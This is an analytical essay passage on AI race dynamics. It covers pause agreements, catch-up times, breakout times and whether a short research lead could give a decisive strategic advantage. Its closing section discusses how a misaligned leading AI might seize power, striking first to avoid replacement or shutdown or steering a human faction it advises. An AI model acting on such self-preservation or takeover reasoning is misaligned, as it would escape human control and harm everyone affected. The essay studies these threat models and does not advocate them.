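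Under Plan A, both countries declare their chips, move them to inspected data centres, and raise the permitted level of capability together. They pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains why the pause has to end. Treaties break down, chips and algorithms improve until dangerous AI needs so little hardware that it can't be detected, and inspectors would probably miss about 1.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

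Even while both sides comply, chips accumulate and the capability gap stays fixed, as in Gan's example of a freeze. A follower that later breaks the agreement therefore catches up sooner. In his model, the extra compute doubles the speed of research every year, and the follower begins six months behind (own calculation of the calendar lead).

| Length of the pause so far | Calendar lead | Catch-up time, baseline follower | Catch-up time, follower with equal compute |
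|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 years | 30 months | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

The calendar lead grows by a year for each year of the pause, because the time since the leader passed the follower's level keeps growing. A government tracking this measure would think its position was improving while the time it had to respond to a breach fell by half.

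The equal-compute follower, six months behind, needs less than six months to catch up even on the first day, because research capacity has grown by about 41% since the leader was at the follower's level and keeps growing during the catch-up. By the same calculation, if A and B are three months apart with equal compute, the catch-up time is 2.6 months at the start of a joint pause, 40 days after one year and about 20 days after two (own arithmetic).

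Inspectors have to detect a breach of the agreement within this shrinking window. If they take ten months, they are quick enough at the start, when the baseline follower needs 12 months to catch up, but too slow a year later, when it needs 8.6. Gan works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive and compares its cost with what each country gains from the pause. In his example the agreement is worth its cost for almost 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring is half as expensive. If the agreement also requires both countries to do the same safety research, it lasts about 25 months at the original cost. Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost no agreement would hold.

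The dates depend on invented values for what each country wants, so they show little more than the direction of the effect. Deterrence in the example is also weak because it requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Plan A would slow a cheating country's secret research if its inspections worked. Gan assumes such a country could run its entire normal research programme in secret, but under Plan A it could secretly use only the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. At an elasticity of 0.5, these would do research at about an eighth of the normal speed (own arithmetic). An open break is the larger danger, because each side could then use all its accumulated chips for research. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" for a very fast acceleration, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction"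 as a safeguard.

Gan's result also assumes that a follower gains something by overtaking the frozen leader, which need not be true. In his baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader after a year. It then has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Even if the leader never detects the cheating and resumes on schedule after three years, it still reaches the level beyond top human experts first, less than four months after resuming. The follower benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

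## When a research lead would be decisive

A temporary lead is worth most to a leader that can use it to gain a permanent one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and defined it as technological and other advantages large enough for one party to "achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries about its AI, also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

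Both definitions concern what the holder could do. Kokotajlo points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a party with such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

It may also be hard to know whether a lead is decisive. The best historical candidate is the United States just after 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Commenters disagreed about this case under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that its air defences were good. A third thought that a country offered even odds of world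 hegemony or destruction would probably decline. A government in the middle of an AI race would have more doubt than these readers did, because it would lack hindsight.

### Kokotajlo's argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo's 2019 argument, with progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, has four premises:

- Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years would have been enough to dominate the world.
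- When progress speeds up, the lead needed shrinks in proportion, so at 10 to 100 times the speed it is between 3 years and 0.3 years.
- Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, so one developer could have one in AI.
- The leader could keep its lead for the few years that the transition lasts.

He concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world. He gave up the last premise when he realised that a general speed-up shortens leads in clock time, but he still defended the others.

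His evidence for the first premise is mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He argued that in a dogfight, only ammunition would limit aircraft 30 years newer than their opponents. Any great power of 1910 could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

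One reader objected that a country's strength depends on the trade and industry of its own time. Germany in 1939 relied on Soviet raw materials that the Russia of 1910 could not have supplied. It had small reserves of fuel and munitions, and the factories of 1910 could not have made enough of the right fuel and steel to replace them, so its tanks would have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered Western Europe before its economy collapsed, or rebuilt the economy in a year or two and conquered the world afterwards. When the reader pressed him about fuel, Kokotajlo conceded that the reader might be right. The reader also cited Afghanistan, where the United States had a huge technological advantage after 2001 and still suffered a political defeat.

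These exchanges support only a weaker form of the first premise. A side with a 30-year lead wins most battles when both sides have supplies. Whether it can conquer the world also depends on what it can produce and whether conquered people submit.

The second premise has little direct evidence. Kokotajlo infers it from one historical comparison, in which a 30-year lead was probably too short to be decisive before the Industrial Revolution and long enough afterwards. If he is right, A would need progress to run 120 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution for its three-month lead to be worth 30 years, or 60 times faster for a six-month lead (own arithmetic). Davidson and Houlden estimate that better software on fixed chips could yield 6 to 16 years of AI progress in total, well short of 30. But these are years of recent AI progress, and nobody knows how many of them equal a year of nineteenth-century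 technological progress.

That uncertainty also affects the third premise. Measured lags between American and Chinese models are around four to eight months. They would be long enough only if progress ran near the top of Kokotajlo's range, where the leader would need 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks. At ten times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, the leader would need three years, which is far longer than any measured lead in AI.

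### Christiano on companies and countries

Christiano's objection, that hoarders fall behind projects that trade, is stronger in a booming economy. Kokotajlo had counted on rich backers, but accepted that a backer able to afford the leading project one year might be comparatively poor a few years later. If the world economy doubled every year, a backer whose wealth stayed the same would be an eighth as rich relative to the economy after three years (own arithmetic). A government has less of this problem because its tax revenue grows with the economy. A company could also sell the use of its AI while hiding how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

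A project with a research lead may also be too small for the lead to be decisive. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. He calculated that if its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. He doubted that such a project could make up the difference by theft, and thought a company that grew dominant by producing things was more likely to have its assets confiscated.

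He allowed one exception, in which the world suddenly discovers that a neglected resource, such as the capacity for AI research, is worth more than everything else. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then find itself with 90%. The change would have to be both fast and unexpected. Governments and companies were already competing hard for AI chips in 2026, so a surprise on that scale looks less likely than it did in 2014.

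Christiano's view was different for countries. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would make this happen sooner. Kokotajlo had not expected him to agree, and suggested that the two had been talking past each other. Kokotajlo had imagined a company taking over the American government from within, through lobbying and activism that used advanced AI and perhaps some dirty tricks, and had never imagined one fighting it.

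Their remaining disagreement is therefore about how easily a small organisation can gain control of a large one. Kokotajlo's favourite precedents are Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Commenters under Grace's post replied that the conquests owed much to epidemics and to many thousands of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI company, or an AI system, could find allies too. The precedents show that a tiny group can win control of a much larger society, but they give little evidence of how often such attempts fail.

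### The claim that any lead becomes insurmountable

A stronger position is that whoever is ahead when AI takes over AI research will stay ahead for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and traces it through its proponents' statements. The doctrine's argument has three steps. First, automated research makes progress compound, so even a small gap grows ever faster. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that its rivals cannot match. Finally, it uses or threatens force to shut down all other AI programmes, which makes its lead permanent.

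Amadori and colleagues report that Anthropic told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could be decisive during rapid acceleration, because the leader could have far superior systems while its rivals had roughly human-level ones.

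Public evidence did not support Anthropic's prediction in 2026. First place among American developers kept changing, and open models stayed several months behind closed ones. The prediction could still come true, since nobody had fully automated AI research by then, and unreleased models may be further apart than public ones.

The first step of the doctrine also proves less than it seems to, because compounding widens the capability gap without delaying an equal follower. To stay ahead permanently, the leader has to complete the last step and stop its rivals before they arrive.

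Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small research lead could be decisive. They ask whether there is some level of AI capability at which the leader could dominate everyone one level below, as the doctrine seems to assume. If progress is continuous, the leader may instead need to be at, say, level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Being first to any particular level would then matter little, and the outcome would depend on how far ahead the leader could get.

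They give several reasons to expect it could not get far enough. Pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, especially if the follower can train on the leader's outputs. A state could steal the leader's model and erase most of the gap. A state that feared domination could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles, and no company could currently prevent this. A leader facing a nuclear power would need an advantage large enough to defeat that power's deterrent.

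They do not regard any of this as conclusive, since security may improve, perhaps with the help of AI, and nobody knows how far governments would go to stop a rival. In a simple table of payoffs, they lower the value of racing from 4 to 3 when the opponent holds back, which makes it equal to what each side gets when neither races. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but in their table it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the opponent races. Their case against racing therefore depends on a further claim, that one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back too.

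### Years of software are not years of factories

A more basic difficulty in turning a research lead into power is that A's lead of two and a half years is in AI progress, and the usual argument for a lead that large is about software. Weapons also require building factories, obtaining materials, running tests and training people, and better software speeds up some of these much more than others.

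Suppose a new weapon would have taken five years before automation, one to design and four to test, equip factories and produce in quantity. If AI makes design 100 times faster and everything else 1.5 times faster, the weapon takes about 2.7 years. B, starting three months later with equal industrial capacity, gets it three months after A. If each can make 10,000 a month, A has 30,000 before B has any (own arithmetic). That is a real advantage, but it comes from a three-month head start in production. A could spend its extra research on a better weapon, but then it would also have to equip factories for that one.

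Ding and Dafoe (2023), whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, argue from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. They think strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a similar objection from sceptics, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

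Other routes to dominance depend less on industry. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks what physical inputs each route needs, and notes that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium while cyberweapons need only a computer. The last column of this table is the author's own assessment.

| Route to dominance | What it needs besides software | How much faster AI research shortens it |
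|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | computers and a way into the target | most of it |
| Political influence | money, access and time for people to respond | part of it |
| Large drone forces | factories, materials and bases | little at first |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | sensors, weapons and near-certainty that they work | little at first |
| Economic dominance | most of the world's output, and control over copying | little at first |

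Even a small advantage might be decisive if an attack needs few physical resources. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that attackers often have the easier job, because they need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. An edge in one crucial field could then matter more than a large general lead. He adds that an attacker that depends on the society it attacks, for electricity, say, must be able to rebuild afterwards. Factories can therefore matter even when the attack itself doesn't require them.

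Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for anyone seeking dominance. Aschenbrenner believes that a large enough lead would defeat them through superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and factories that make thousands of interceptors for every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike even if superintelligent AI planned it. Such a strike would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 5%, and on average three survive (own arithmetic). The attacker also could not rehearse the full strike beforehand.

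### Outgrowing the world instead of conquering it

A leading country might gain dominance without violence if its economy grew much larger than everyone else's. Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. At present, each country's economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate, so large and small economies keep their relative sizes. If AI and robots could do all work, output could pay for more of them, they would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

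His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. If one bloc starts with 55% of world output and another with 45%, the larger one has about 76% by the time it has grown tenfold and 96% by the time it has grown a hundredfold (own arithmetic).

The starting share matters because countries trade. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three quarters traded with one another, they would form the larger bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of world output (own arithmetic),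 close to his figure of about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

Davidson's main doubt is whether the leading country could stop others from copying its technology. An AI system can design a robot, but most existing factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn large sums by helping, say, German manufacturers build the new machines, which would then be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely take the form of a coalition that excludes authoritarian countries.

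A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more confident, arguing that leaks should fall sharply once AI systems do all the research, because no employees will know the secrets and no human spies can join the staff. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, and perhaps of months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The argument is stronger for secrets inside a data centre than for machines that customers can take apart.

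If software reaches its ceiling early and industry takes many more years to expand, followers will have equally good AI for most of that expansion. A leader whose software was better for a few months would then gain little economically, unless it had used those months to restrict what others could build.

### How long the gap lasts and how long power takes to build

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the leader has a large enough advantage and how long it needs to turn that advantage into power, which Pimpale calls the breakout time. He asks, for example, whether an employee could achieve dominance by controlling a superintelligent system for a few hours, or a military faction by controlling one for a few days. If the breakout time is longer than the advantage lasts, the research lead is not decisive, however large it was at its peak.

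How long the advantage lasts depends on what kind of advantage is needed. If a certain level of AI makes some attack possible and rivals can defend themselves once they reach the same level, the leader's advantage lasts exactly as long as its calendar lead. A would have three months, whether its multiplier was 10 or 1,000.

If the leader must instead be a certain distance ahead, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of levels 30 and 15, the opening lasts only while the gap is at least that wide. The next table uses the accelerating case from the discussion of returns to research, in which r is 3 and λα, which allows for duplicated work and the need for compute, is 0.3, so k is 0.2. A's software hits its ceiling one month before t*, the date at which the formula would make it infinitely good. At that point it is 1,024 times as good as B's with a three-month lead, and about 16,800 times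 as good with a six-month lead. The table shows how long A's software is at least a given number of times as good as B's, for the running example and for a lead twice as long (own arithmetic).

| Advantage in software that A needs | Three-month calendar lead | Six-month calendar lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.5 months | 15 months |
| 32 times | 4 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |
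| 1,000 times | less than a day | 4 months |

A leader that needs only a tenfold advantage can use it for more than twice as long as its calendar lead. One that needs a thousandfold advantage has almost no time to use it with a three-month lead, but has four months with a six-month lead. Lengthening a calendar lead can therefore change the outcome much more than one would expect from the added months. However, the ceiling is a guess, and the estimates of the longest periods rest on the assumption that B cannot copy A's software during that time.

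These times are long enough for a cyberattack, if a cyberattack alone could win, and might be long enough for a political takeover. They are much too short for the weapon that takes 2.7 years. A leader could start building factories before it gained its software lead, but it would have to know which weapons to build before its better AI had designed them. Its rivals would also see the factories.

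Factories might eventually speed up too. Davidson thinks physical infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology. If it grew that fast while the leader still had a large software advantage, breakout times for drones and interceptors would fall to months. A software lead of months is most dangerous to others when a country already has many robots and idle factories that the new software can run.

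### Whether to act before rivals draw level

A leader with a temporary chance to dominate is under pressure to use it. Suppose a government values dominating the world at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued coexistence at 70. It gains from trying only if it thinks the attempt has more than a 70% chance of success. But suppose it also believes that, if it waits, there is a 50% chance that its rival will dominate it, an outcome it values at 10. Waiting is then worth only 40, so fear of the rival makes an attempt worthwhile at any chance of success above 40% (own arithmetic).

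The rival can make the same calculation. Its best time to stop the leader is before the breakout is complete, and a shorter breakout forces it to act earlier and on weaker evidence. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would start a war to stop a breakout. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not end an AI programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the researchers think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. AI capability is also hard to measure, so two countries could each believe they would win.

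The United States could therefore benefit from showing that it will not use a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* covers measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave, using hardware to keep the systems from having certain capabilities, and setting rules on who in the government may use them. Such promises are easier to believe if other countries can check them, which is difficult if the leading country keeps its best models secret.

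Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should use its lead to bargain, offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on superintelligent AI. Amadori and colleagues note that such plans depend on democracies staying ahead, which even the plans' advocates do not confidently predict. The offer also has to come while the lead is convincing. In the running example, B automates its research only about three months after A does, and A would have to prove its lead and negotiate within that time.

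A leader that waits gives up its opening but may lose little else. If rivals cannot gain a decisive advantage either, because their openings are as short and their weapons take as long to build, letting them catch up restores the previous balance. The case for acting first is strongest when the leader believes its rival would have a longer opening or a faster route to power, and a government under pressure is likely to overestimate both.

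### When the leading system is itself misaligned

All of this assumes that people control the leading AI, and Kokotajlo's main worry was that they might not. In 2019 he considered two ways a decisive advantage could matter. A misaligned AI inside the leading project might take over the world, or a project with well-aligned AI might decline to take over and instead use its power to, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. When he imagined a company taking over a government, the company was usually already controlled by AI systems it had built or bought.

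In that case, if a leader acts to secure its advantage, its AI may end up holding that advantage instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that rapid self-improvement would not guarantee dominance. A decisive advantage requires someone to remain in control of the leading systems, and the faster those systems improve, the less time people have to check them. If AI speeds up research enough to fit years of progress into three months, each week without testing also becomes riskier. If A spends two months of its three-month lead checking its systems, it keeps a one-month lead over an equal rival. Without those checks, A may not know whether it or its AI holds the advantage.

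A misaligned system would also have limited time to act. Another developer's AI might catch up with it, its own developer might replace it with a newer model, or people might discover its goals and shut it down. Sotala argues that an AI under immediate threat might attack even if it was unsure that it could rebuild afterwards, because waiting could be worse for its goals. Rendall and colleagues describe this danger as a security dilemma, in which people and the AI each have reason to strike first although both would prefer to cooperate.

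The AI's goals also affect how large an advantage it needs. Sotala points out that a system that cares about living people would need subtler methods, and so more capability, than one that is indifferent to them. An AI that depends on the human economy would also need more capability, since an attack that destroyed the power grid would destroy the AI too. This protection weakens as people automate more factories and power stations.

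An AI would not need to fight alone, either. In a reply under Grace's post, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. Such an AI could use that faction's armies and factories, which would shorten its breakout time considerably. By 2021 he had shifted his attention from decisive advantages to points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome. Such a point could come well before any AI was able to conquer the world, for instance if a government already depended on the AI's advice.
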